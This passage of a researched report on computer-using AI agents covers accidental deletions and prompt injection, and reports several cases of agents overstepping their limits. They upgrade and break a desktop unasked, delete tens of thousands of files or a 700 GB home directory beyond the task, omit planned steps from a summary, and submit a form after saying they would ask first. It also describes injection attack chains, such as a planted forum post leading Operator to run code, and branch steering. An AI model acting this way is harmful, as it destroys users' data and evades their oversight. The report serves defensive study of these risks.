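Suppose there are 999 labelled actions, 40 of them harmful, and the user sets *α* at 0.01. The sum plus one can be at most 10, so CORA may let through nine of the 40. If the tenth-lowest score among the harmful actions is 0.31, the threshold goes just below 0.31, and CORA stops the other 31. The guarantee still holds with a poor Guardian, but the user is interrupted more often, because the Guardian gives some harmful actions low scores and this forces the threshold down.

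A budget of 0.01 limits harmful executed actions to an average of 1% of all *proposed* actions, including those that CORA stops. Feng and colleagues describe it as ensuring that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, which is a slightly stronger claim than the formula supports. If CORA executes only half of the proposals, up to 2% of the executed actions could be harmful.

The budget also has to be small compared with how often harm occurs. If only five of the 999 labelled actions were harmful, the formula would allow CORA to execute everything, since 6/1,000 is below 1%. Over the 318 steps of an average OSWorld 2.0 run, a budget of 1% per action allows about three harmful actions. A budget of one in 10,000 would be more reassuring, but it requires at least 9,999 labelled actions, even if none of the harmful ones gets through. The loss also counts every harm as 1, so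 the rent and the coffee again count equally.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, roughly that the new action comes from the same mix of situations as the labelled ones, so shuffling them together would make no difference. This assumption often fails on phones because apps change their layout, users install new ones, and each action in a task depends on the one before. CORA can give more weight to labelled actions from apps that are common in actual use, and its developers divide the data into blocks to reduce the dependence between actions. These corrections help with gradual changes, but they don't restore the guarantee against an attacker who designs a screen to get a low score.

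Feng and colleagues tested CORA on Phone-Harm, their own set of 150 harmful and 150 benign tasks. On the harmful set, CORA handled 79.8% of tasks correctly, compared with 44.4% for the AutoGLM phone agent without a safeguard and 37.5% for GPT-5. CORA's harm rate was 4.37%, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM and 0.40% for GPT-5. The researchers argue that an agent can get a low harm rate by doing very little. That is a fair point about GPT-5, but CORA still had a slightly higher harm rate than the agent without a safeguard.

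CORA's rate of needless interventions was 0.42% on the benign tasks and 19.23% on the harmful ones. On MobileRisk, another group's benchmark, it caught 76% of the risky cases, more than any rival, but also flagged 54% of the safe ones. A user who had to respond to that many false alarms would soon stop reading them.

### Training for safety and skill together

An agent needs a separate checker only to the extent that its own judgement is poor. In *Beyond Task Completion* (September 2026), Kang, Yin and colleagues tried to improve that judgement by teaching a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to do tasks and avoid harm in the same training. They call the result SCOPE.

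The training data contained 2,199 successful runs of ordinary tasks and 460 runs in which the agent avoided a hazard, such as a fake login page, and still finished the task. It also contained 81 refusals of requests that were harmful or had no safe solution. After learning from these examples, the model practised ordinary tasks by trial and error, with rewards for completing them.

The researchers measured skill with OSWorld and safety with OS-BLIND, a benchmark by Ding and colleagues in which instructions look harmless but lead to harm in context. "Attack avoidance" is the share of OS-BLIND tasks in which the agent doesn't complete the harmful action.

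| Training | OSWorld tasks completed (%) | Attack avoidance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.80 | 5.00 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.03 | 6.70 |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.19 | 13.00 |
| Ordinary tasks, hazards and refusals | 49.72 | 66.30 |
| The same, then practice | 54.17 | 64.30 |

Training on ordinary tasks made the agent more capable but left it almost as unsafe as before. The 81 refusals made up only 3% of the examples but accounted for most of the improvement in safety. Kang and colleagues think the original model could already refuse in words, but training to finish tasks had given it no examples of when to stop. When they replaced the hazard examples with more refusals, avoidance stayed at 66.70%, but OSWorld completion fell to 43.21%. The hazard examples seem to help the agent keep working when there is a safe way to do so.

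Attack avoidance is a crude measure, as the researchers acknowledge, because it counts refusing, finding a safe path and getting stuck equally. Getting stuck probably explains little of the gain, because OpenCUA-7B, a much weaker agent that completed only 29% of OSWorld tasks, still avoided just 1.7% of the attacks. A greater concern is that the final stage of practice, which rewarded only task completion, lowered avoidance by two points. Much longer practice of the same kind might lower it further.

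SCOPE learns to continue, go around a hazard or refuse, but not to ask the user, which the agent with two Sams in its address book needs to do.

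## Deleted files and drives: accidents without an attacker

Agents have also destroyed files and disabled computers when nobody was attacking them and the user had asked for something harmless. In a well-known early case from 2024, Buck Shlegeris used a small harness he had written to let Claude run commands on his laptop. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. He asked Claude to open a secure connection to his desktop computer but didn't give it the desktop's network address.

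Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* describes what happened next, quoting The Register. The agent scanned the network, found the desktop and logged in to an account with administrator rights. It needed no password because the laptop held the right keys. Shlegeris expected it to stop there, but it upgraded a batch of software, including the core of the operating system. It then edited the settings of the program that starts the computer and rebooted the desktop, which no longer started.

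Shlegeris had watched some of this and let it continue because it amused him. A Slashdot commenter pointed out that, under his standing instructions, the agent didn't need to ask before installing software and should generally continue without the user if it could. The desktop's login message showed 227 available updates. These details make the upgrade less strange, since nothing in the request specified when the job was finished.

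Later accidents have cost people more. The agents did the damage in the cases below with commands and scripts, not with the cursor.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. The post has disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and nobody has independently confirmed the loss.

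The project analysed historical data on stock options. The developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026). The eleventh was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror.

Antipov (2026) explains the error in a Russian report, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the original project. The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files they led to. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted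 files, only 7,332 of which belonged to the old mirror.

The script also deleted files in the folder where Git, a version-control program, kept the project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no current copy on a remote server. Reddit users suggested recovery software and Windows' shadow copies, which might have restored some of the files.

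The agent promptly admitted that it had broken something and told the developer to stop and read, but the script had already finished.

### 700 GB lost while testing a safeguard

A month earlier, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had grown tired of agents filling his disk with temporary files. *Bad news*, a thread Guillemot (2026) posted on 26 August, describes how he asked Claude Fable for a fix. Each agent would get its own part of `/tmp`, the usual folder for temporary files on Linux, and a script would empty it afterwards. But an agent left open for a week might still need its files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Fable proposed checking which agents were still running, but Guillemot told it the code was far too complicated.

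Fable then had a fresh copy of the model check its work for flaws. Anthropic's harness flagged the session as risky and switched it to an older model, Opus 5, and then to an even older one, Opus 4.8. According to *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn* (Habbe, 2026), Opus 4.8 found a real danger in the script, which could follow a link inside the temporary folder to other parts of the disk. The Windows developer had run into much the same problem in September. The agent therefore wrote a "safe" deletion tool, meant to touch only temporary files, and tested it.

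Accounts differ on how the deletion happened. Guillemot wrote that the agent tested the safeguard by running a delete command on his home directory, the folder that holds all of a user's files, and that the safeguard didn't work. Habbe gives the same account. *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the test only compared file paths and correctly marked the home directory as off limits. A clean-up step then reused a variable from the test that still held the home directory's path, and deleted everything there. Tom's Hardware also attributes the deletion to a variable collision.

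In either version, the agent used the path of a real home directory when a folder of worthless files would have been enough. If Guillemot's version is right, the test was safe only if the tool worked, which is what the test was meant to check.

Guillemot stopped the process when he noticed, but it had already deleted about 700 GB, including a week's work, and left the junk in `/tmp` in place. Here too the evidence comes from the user, although he published it under his own name.

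Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to an older model may have contributed, and 凤凰网 argues that weaker models make more mistakes with details such as file paths. This is plausible but unproven, because nobody knows whether Fable would have written the same line. Opus 4.8 also led the June results on OSWorld 2.0, so it was hardly a weak model. One developer has nevertheless written a script that pauses the session whenever such a switch happens.

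### How a narrow deletion becomes a wide one

The accidents follow a similar course:

1. The request leaves something open. Shlegeris didn't say where to stop. The Windows developer did say to leave the originals alone, but not how to clear away the old copy.
2. The agent acts on a wrong assumption about the machine, for example that a junction is an ordinary folder. In another case from August 2026, the agent took the user's profile directory for a temporary backup, as the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* puts it.
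3. The command runs with the user's permissions, so the operating system has no reason to object.
4. The command is irreversible. Deleting from the command line normally bypasses the trash.
5. Nothing interrupts it. A script can delete hundreds of files a second, so a person who notices something odd has usually noticed too late.

A small programming slip is enough to start this off. Here is a schematic script, in no real programming language, that should clear one folder belonging to a user called Ana:

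```
base   = "/home/ana/"
folder = "old-scans"
DELETE EVERYTHING IN (base + folder)
```

The script joins the two pieces of text and empties `/home/ana/old-scans`. Suppose it reads the folder's name from a settings file, and the name is missing. Many command-line scripts treat a missing value as empty text and continue without an error. The joined path is then `/home/ana/`, and the script deletes everything in Ana's home folder. The script's last line is the same in both cases, so someone who reads only that line will see nothing wrong.

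A stray symbol in a command can have the same effect. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. According to Claude's own diagnosis from the log, quoted in Willison (2025), the command should have removed three folders (`tests`, `patches` and `plan`), but it ended with `~/`, which is shorthand for the home directory.

A script can refuse to run when a value is empty, which would protect Ana. That wouldn't have protected Guillemot if 凤凰网's version is right, because the variable held a valid path to the wrong place. It wouldn't have helped the Windows developer either, because the path was correct and the links inside the folder caused the problem. A more general safeguard is to find where every file really is, reject any outside the intended folder, and count the rest before deleting anything. Renaming the old mirror would have been safer still, because renaming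 a folder doesn't affect whatever its links point to.

A confirmation question would also be more useful if it included a count of the files. The developer had asked for a new mirror, so they would have said yes to "Delete the old mirror?" but probably not to "Delete 55,550 files, most of them outside the mirror?"

### Harmless instructions in the laboratory

These reports describe dramatic incidents, so they can't show how agents usually behave when a harmless request leads to danger. Ding and colleagues tested this under controlled conditions in April 2026 with OS-BLIND, the benchmark later used to measure SCOPE's safety. Two experts wrote 300 tasks by hand, each with an instruction that looks harmless. In 159 tasks, the danger is already in the environment, such as a phishing page or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141, the agent causes the harm by carrying out the task, for instance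 by sending someone outside the company a document that contains passwords.

The researchers failed an agent only if it caused concrete harm, such as by entering personal details on a phishing page rather than just opening it. Each agent attempted every task three times, and an attack counted as successful if any of the three runs caused harm.

| Agent | Attack success rate, danger in the environment (%) | Attack success rate, harm caused by the agent (%) |
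|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 96.2 | 91.5 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 62.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.7 | 40.4 |
| CoAct-1 (GPT-5 directing Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | 93.1 | 92.2 |

The open models, including the two EvoCUA agents, never explicitly refused a task. The Claude models refused some, but mostly within the first few steps, and they rarely became cautious again later. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to be openly malicious, the attack success rate fell substantially, so the models could evidently recognise many of these harms when the user stated them explicitly.

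CoAct-1 splits a job between a model that plans and a model that operates the screen. This raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's overall rate from 73.0% to 92.7%. The operating model receives one small, harmless-looking subtask at a time. Sonnet couldn't work out what the user originally wanted even when the researchers gave it all the subtasks together.

The rates count a task as harmful if any of its three attempts went wrong, so they can overstate the risk of a single run. Sonnet's 73.0% could mean that anywhere from 24% of runs ended in harm (if each affected task went wrong once) to 73% (if each went wrong every time). The Claude models tested also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

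The benchmark provides little evidence about deletion. Only 14 of the 300 tasks involve sabotaging the system, and in more than half the danger is a trap that someone would have set in real life. But the finding that caution fades after the first steps fits the deletions fairly well. Guillemot's agent reviewed the risks of its script and then lost the files in a test, and the Windows developer's agent completed ten jobs before it went wrong.

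### People delete things too

Some Slashdot commenters thought Shlegeris's agent had behaved like a typical Linux user, and the loss of a television season in October 2026 lends their comparison some support. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, about a month before the premiere. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the agent had deleted the season and hundreds of days of work. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises their account. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical breakdown.

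*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but the premiere has moved to 2027. TV4 has an interest in its supplier's reputation, but human error is still the most likely cause, because a named executive backs TV4's account and nobody has publicly backed the claim that an AI was responsible.

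A person's mistaken command runs as fast as an agent's. But an agent can write several throwaway scripts in an afternoon, and its user is often doing something else instead of reading them.

Many Reddit users told the Windows developer to keep a copy on a remote server. With a current remote copy, the developer would have lost only a morning or so to restoring files, plus any work since the last upload. The copy has to be somewhere the agent can't write, though. The project's Git history was a sort of backup, but it sat in a folder the script could reach. Snapshots, which record the state of a whole disk so that the user can restore it, have the same weakness if the agent has administrator rights.

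Counting on recovering deleted files from the disk is risky. In the December 2025 case, the Mac's solid-state drive had already cleared the freed space by the time the user tried to recover the files, according to Docker's *coding agent horror stories the rm rf incident*. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has a reason to tell such stories, but solid-state drives routinely clear space this way.

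A virtual machine protects everything outside it. If Shlegeris's desktop had been one, he could have gone back to a snapshot from before the upgrade. But an agent can still delete work inside the virtual machine, including the only copy of a project. Users also skip setting one up because it takes effort, and Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run on Windows unless the user has WSL2, a Linux environment for Windows.

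Backups and virtual machines can't undo effects outside the computer. If the agent emails `lease.pdf` to the wrong Sam, restoring the disk removes the sent message from the user's records but leaves it in Sam's inbox. A bank may reverse a mistaken payment, though sometimes only if the recipient agrees. Restoring a backup also can't make leaked passwords secret again, although the user can change them.

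Shared servers are an awkward middle case because people keep changing the data after an agent deletes some of it. Suppose an agent deletes part of a company's customer database at 10 a.m. and someone notices at 4 p.m. Restoring the 9 a.m. backup recovers the deleted records but erases everything employees have entered since. The company can instead merge the two versions by hand, but this is slow and introduces new errors.

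Damage that goes unnoticed can also outlast the backups. If an agent overwrites an old lease and nobody looks for it until the following year, the last backup of the original may be gone.

### Why incident counts give no failure rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells AI security software, so its list is best used as leads to check.

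Even a perfect list of accidents wouldn't show how dangerous agents are, because a failure rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of tasks, and the number of tasks is unknown. If the 188 accidents came from a million tasks, the rate would be about one in 5,300, which would worry anyone who uses an agent daily. If they came from a billion, it would be about one in 5.3 million, which would be a very good record. The task count would also have to exclude tasks in which the agent couldn't delete anything, since including them would understate the rate for people who let agents delete things.

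The number of accidents is also uncertain. Most people who lose a folder don't write about it, and a company that loses a database has reasons to keep quiet. But a dramatic case can be counted several times, or counted wrongly. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* included TV4's denial, but anyone counting headlines would have counted the Swedish season as lost.

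OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks gives a rate, but not one of real losses, because another model simulated the results. The companies that run the agents are best placed to measure the real rate. They could randomly sample sessions in which an agent had permission to delete files and publish how often it deleted something the user wanted to keep. Testing the claim that people are just as careless would require the same figures for people.

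## Instructions hidden on the screen: prompt injection

An attacker who can get an agent to read a few sentences may be able to cause the same kinds of damage on purpose. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. It has no complete fix because of how language models take in text.

Web developers once had a similar problem, when people typed database commands into the name field of a form and the database ran them. They fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that nothing in the data could count as a command. Language models have no such separation between the user's request and the contents of the screen. Developers label who supplied each part of the input and train the model to give the user's part more weight, but this learned behavior can fail.

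Telling the model to ignore every instruction on the screen wouldn't work, because many legitimate tasks require following them. The expense task in OSWorld 2.0 requires the agent to follow a tutorial in a PDF. Someone who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the installation steps on a web page, but not an extra step a stranger added in the comments.

### Why a screen makes this worse

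An agent that works from screenshots takes in everything visible on the screen as input. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, a Microsoft study by Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), points out that an attacker can put instructions in a banner, a tooltip or a picture. A filter that scans a web page's text will miss words that exist only as pixels.

The agent's actions are also harder to check. A call to an email function includes the recipient's address, so a simple program can block messages to strangers, but a click contains only a pair of screen coordinates. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that point.

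A hijacked agent acts with all the permissions it already has, including access to the user's logged-in accounts. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because an attacker who lacks those permissions tricks the program into using them.

A page with planted instructions can affect every agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim. The effect can also outlast the task if the agent saves the instructions in its memory or in a skill, as a later section explains.

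### From a forum post to a running program

Jones and colleagues got OpenAI's Operator to run an attacker's code by planting a post on a technical forum. In outline, the attack went like this:

1. The agent read the post, which looked like a helpful tip. It recommended a text editor that runs in the browser and explained where to save files.
2. The agent installed the editor, which could write files to the computer's disk.
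3. It saved two small settings files that changed what the computer did when someone opened a spreadsheet.
4. It downloaded an ordinary public spreadsheet and clicked on it.
5. The computer ran the attacker's command.

Installing an editor, saving some text and opening a spreadsheet were harmful only in combination, so a checker that judged each step separately would miss the attack. The command ran inside Operator's container and didn't reach the user's own computer, but the agent does its work in that container. The researchers told OpenAI, which blocked access to the sensitive folders and tightened the sandbox.

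### Microsoft's seven classes of risk

Jones and colleagues sort the weaknesses they found into seven classes.

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Deceptive screens | The agent clicks something that isn't what it looks like, or that changed after the screenshot |
| Code execution | Harmless-looking steps combine to run an attacker's program |
| Exposed reasoning | The agent's working notes reveal its plans or private information |
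| Bypassed approval | The agent takes a risky action for a safe one and doesn't ask the user |
| Indirect prompt injection | The agent treats a stranger's text as instructions |
| Unclear identity | Websites and logs can't distinguish the agent from the user, and the agent does more than the user delegated |
| Harmful content | The agent repeats false claims or puts private data where it doesn't belong |

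The forum post was one of three scenarios that the researchers tested in depth. In another, a user asked Operator to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. The page's only visible button was placed exactly over a hidden form on a different site. The agent clicked the button and submitted a simulated payment without asking for approval. A person would probably have clicked it too. Even a model that understood language perfectly would still click the button, so the better protection is for the payment site to require a fresh login, as the researchers recommend.

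The third scenario is weaker evidence because the researchers edited the logging code themselves, which the remote attacker they worry about couldn't do. They redirected the agent's reasoning into a file on the desktop, with a name suggesting that only administrators would read it. In that file, the agent wrote down planned steps that it left out of its summary for the user.

In a smaller test, someone told the agent to fill in a form "ASAP". It found the user's name and phone number in a local text file, entered them, and sometimes submitted the form, although it had stated that it would ask first.

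The classes overlap (the hidden payment form falls under four of them). Jones and colleagues report that several of Microsoft's internal agents had the same weaknesses, so the problem wasn't specific to Operator. The study gives no success rates, and measuring how often such attacks work would take a benchmark.

### RedTeamCUA: 864 attacks on a copied internet

To measure this without harming anyone, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, connected OSWorld's virtual desktop to private copies of forum, file-sharing and workplace chat websites. The user always wants something innocent, such as installing a program with help from a forum page. The attacker wants the agent to steal a file, delete or corrupt data, or disable part of the computer. Pairing nine innocent goals with 24 malicious ones gives 216 combinations. Each has four versions, because the user's request can be vague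 or specific and the planted instruction can be in words or code, for a total of 864 tests.

The attacker can write only where an ordinary user can, such as in a comment or a chat message. Scripts check whether the damage occurred, because an injection could also mislead a language model acting as judge. OS-Harm, a benchmark in the next section, uses such a judge.

| Agent | Attack succeeded (%) | Agent attempted the harmful task (%) |
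|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 92.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with computer-use tools | 42.9 | 64.4 |
| Operator, user approves everything | 30.9 | 47.8 |
| Operator, user stops every flagged attack | 7.6 | 14.1 |

These conditions favour the attacker. Each test began on the page with the planted text, the text suited the user's request, and an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs. But Operator's 7.6% rate applies only if the user reads every warning and makes the right decision. Real users get tired of warnings, so Operator's practical rate was probably between 7.6% and 30.9%.

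No agent managed to steal a file on the forum or the file-sharing site, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in about half of the cases. It failed because the job took too many steps. This is worrying, since newer agents are much better at jobs with many steps.

Liao and colleagues later tested newer models on 50 of the most successful attacks, this time starting from the beginning of the user's task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out 50% of the attacks, and in 15 of the 50 runs it never found the page with the planted text. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely failed to find the page and carried out 83%. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 50%, and in the other 25 runs it recognised the attack and ignored it, which Opus 4.5 had done in only three. These rates can't be compared directly with those in the table, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked well.

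Extra defences did little on the same 50 attacks. The best detection program found 30% of the injections. Attack success rates stayed near 50% when the agent's standing instructions included a warning, and also when the agent used a model specially trained to put trusted instructions above untrusted data. Reading the accessibility tree instead of screenshots lowered the attack success rate but could make the agent worse at its ordinary work.

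### The rates in 2026

Newer models resist injection better. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents, and keeps the attacks that work on several models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for 1,810 of these attacks. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios cover coding and function calls as well as computer use, so these rates don't measure screen control alone.

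Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, uses an earlier set of 1,130 Gray Swan attacks. Over 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate was about a third higher on OpenAI's set, so that set is harder, at least for Sol, and Opus 5's rate can't be compared directly with Astra's. But Astra's rate is about four times Opus 5's, a much larger difference, so Opus 5 may well be more robust.

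Both cards' Gray Swan figures come from fixed lists of attacks, but a real attacker can invent new ones. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that adjusts its attacks based on what works. The Shade results below are for computer use with the models' extended reasoning switched on. The Opus 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's earlier card for that model.

| Model | Single attempts that succeeded, no safeguards (%) | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts, no safeguards (%) | Single attempts, with safeguards (%) | Scenarios, with safeguards (%) |
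|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8 | 78.6 | 9.7 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14 | 50.0 | 5.11 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54 | 7.1 | 0.25 | 7.1 |

The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 tests had only 14 scenarios, so 7.1% is one scenario. The safeguards here mostly inspect what the agent reads and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. For Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded in seven scenarios without the safeguards and eight with them, a difference that is presumably due to chance.

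Anthropic warns that this test is unrealistically hard, because real attackers usually don't know exactly what the agent is doing and might get noticed if they made 200 attempts on one target. But a 0% attack success rate against one attacker doesn't show that a model can resist a stronger one. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both had a rate of 0% against an earlier version of Shade, even after 200 attempts. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker, and the rate for Opus 4.6 rose to 78.6% without any change to the model.

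The same caution applies to the browser results. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of 129 browser scenarios without safeguards, and in none with Anthropic's strongest set, which also blocks dangerous actions before they are carried out. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. Zero out of 129 is a very good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of them (at 95% confidence). Each attacker also had only ten attempts.

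A more capable model is not necessarily more robust to prompt injection. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, in 71 of the 129 scenarios. They succeeded against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 in nine.

### Fifteen attempts, or two hundred

Attack rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

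1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For GPT-6 Astra, *k* is 15 and the result is 0.085, so *p* is 1 − 0.915^(1/15), or about 0.6% per attempt. The same calculation gives about 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

But the attempts aren't independent, as the models with published rates for both one attempt and many attempts show.

| Model and test | One attempt (%) | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent (%) | Measured (%) |
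|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8 | 200 | over 99.99 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54 | 200 | 66 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's attacks | 3.1 | 15 | 38 | 20.0 |

All 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in more than a fifth of the scenarios. If attempts were independent, with a 17.8% chance of success each, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after eight attempts, and the chance of 200 straight failures would be about one in a hundred million billion.

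The reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Opus 5 is the clearest example. Its 0.54% average comes from 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. About 7.5% of the attempts in that scenario worked.

When success rates differ between scenarios, the measured rate over many attempts is always lower than the formula's prediction. Working backwards from that rate therefore gives too low a figure for one attempt. For Sol, the 20.0% over 15 attempts would imply 1.5% per attempt, about half the measured 3.1%. Astra's average rate for a single attempt is therefore probably higher than 0.6%.

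A user's risk therefore depends more on the kind of task than on the average success rate of attacks. An agent may be nearly immune when it reads email but easy to hijack when it installs software. An attacker, however, can target more agents instead of retrying the same one. If 10,000 agents each read a page with planted instructions once and 0.6% of them follow the instructions, about 60 users are harmed, whether or not the attempts are independent.

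### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and rewarding it for resisting. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to write malicious instructions, and trains the model to ignore them while still finishing the legitimate task. On OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so failures became about 18 times rarer. Those tests also use GPT-Red, so the drop in the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks, from 27.0% to 8.5%, is better evidence that Astra can resist attacks from other sources.

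Training protects the agent in any task, including one that nobody planned for. It reduces the agent's usefulness only a little, because the agent can still look at the screen after every click and change its plan. Training might make a model too suspicious to follow a harmless PDF tutorial, and an attack success rate wouldn't measure that. But agents' scores on ordinary work are rising, which suggests that this isn't a large problem so far.

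Training makes a model less likely to obey planted instructions but does not guarantee that it will refuse them. An attacker who finds wording that works can make the agent do anything it has access to do. Additional filters reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reduced the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% by adding improved safeguards around the model.

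### Keeping the planner away from the screen

The alternative is to keep untrusted content away from the model that chooses the actions. CaMeL, a 2025 design for agents that call functions, does this by splitting the work between two models. Foerster and colleagues adapted it for agents that use a screen.

Suppose a user wants to download a lease from a letting agency's website. The first model, the planner, sees only this request. Before the agent acts, the planner writes a complete program to open the site, close any cookie banner, find the download link and click it. Ordinary software then runs the program. The second model sees the screen but can only answer the program's questions, such as "Is a cookie banner visible?" or "Where is the download link?" If the page contains an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger, the agent can't follow it, because the program has no step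 for sending email and the planner never sees the page.

This guarantee, called control-flow integrity, covers every possible wording of an attack and holds even if the second model is fooled.

The planner has to anticipate everything that might appear on the screen. Its plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, about half of which went unused in each run. Earlier plans for function-calling agents averaged 52 lines and four branches.

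The attacker can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They built an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner, so when the agent followed its plan's instruction to close the banner, it clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped this for one type of advertisement but not another. Asking a second model to check the first worked only when the checker was so strict that it interfered with normal tasks. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels, which no one would recognize as instructions, defeated even a strict checker.

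Branch steering is less dangerous than ordinary injection because the attacker can only misdirect actions that are already in the plan. This limit offers more protection when the plan downloads a lease than when it transfers money.

### What the separation costs

Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The figure comes from 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection. With the protection, the agent completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt.

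The lower figure is closer to what a user would get. Five attempts help only if something can identify the right one, and a user would not want an agent to submit an expense claim five times to keep the best version. The planner can write several plans in advance, but the researchers leave open how to choose among them before any has run.

The 19% improvement reported for UI-TARS, a small open model, has the same weakness. It comes from comparing the best of three protected attempts with one unprotected attempt. With one attempt each, and excluding 30 tasks that the benchmark passes automatically, the protected agent completed 51 tasks and the unprotected one about 60. Protection adds a modest amount of computation, using 1.88 times as many tokens.

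The results should improve as planners do, since the choice of planner mattered more than the choice of model looking at the screen. But some of the loss is inherent in the design, because preventing malicious instructions on the screen from reaching the planner also blocks useful ones, such as the expense task's tutorial or the email that changes that task partway through.

Separation therefore makes most sense for predictable tasks with dangerous access, such as paying the same supplier every month, especially if a person approves the plan first. Open-ended work needs an agent that can react to what it reads, so it has to rely on training and filters. The safest additional step for such work is to keep the agent logged out of any account it doesn't need.

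Developers also have to apply the separation to the whole system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that protecting each agent with CaMeL isn't enough when agents pass work to one another. If one agent summarises a web page and a second plans from that summary, an injection in the page can influence the second agent's plan.

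## Harmful requests carried out on a desktop: CUAHarm and OS-Harm

Sometimes the user is the attacker. A chatbot that agrees to a harmful request produces text that someone still has to act on, but an agent can carry out the request itself. So it matters whether a model that refuses a request in conversation also refuses it when it can control a computer.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests computer-using agents with CUAHarm, a benchmark of 104 harmful requests. Half are common malicious prompts that a chatbot could answer in text, such as a request for a fake news story or a drug recipe. The other 52 require the agent to act on a computer, for example by turning off its firewall, changing the revenue figure in a company document or deleting the system's logs.

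For each computer task, the harness restores a sandboxed Linux machine to a saved state and gives the agent the instruction, the machine's password and up to 15 steps. As in OSWorld, a script then checks the machine's final state, for example whether the firewall is off. An agent therefore gets no credit if it agrees to help but fails, or if it falsely reports that it has finished.

The researchers used no jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals), and each model tried each task once.

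| Model | Computer tasks completed with commands (%) | Computer tasks refused, with commands (%) | Computer tasks completed through the screen (%) | Common prompts answered in chat (%) | Common prompts answered as an agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 55.8 | 21.2 | 7.7 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 57.7 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 30.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.8 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 21.2 |
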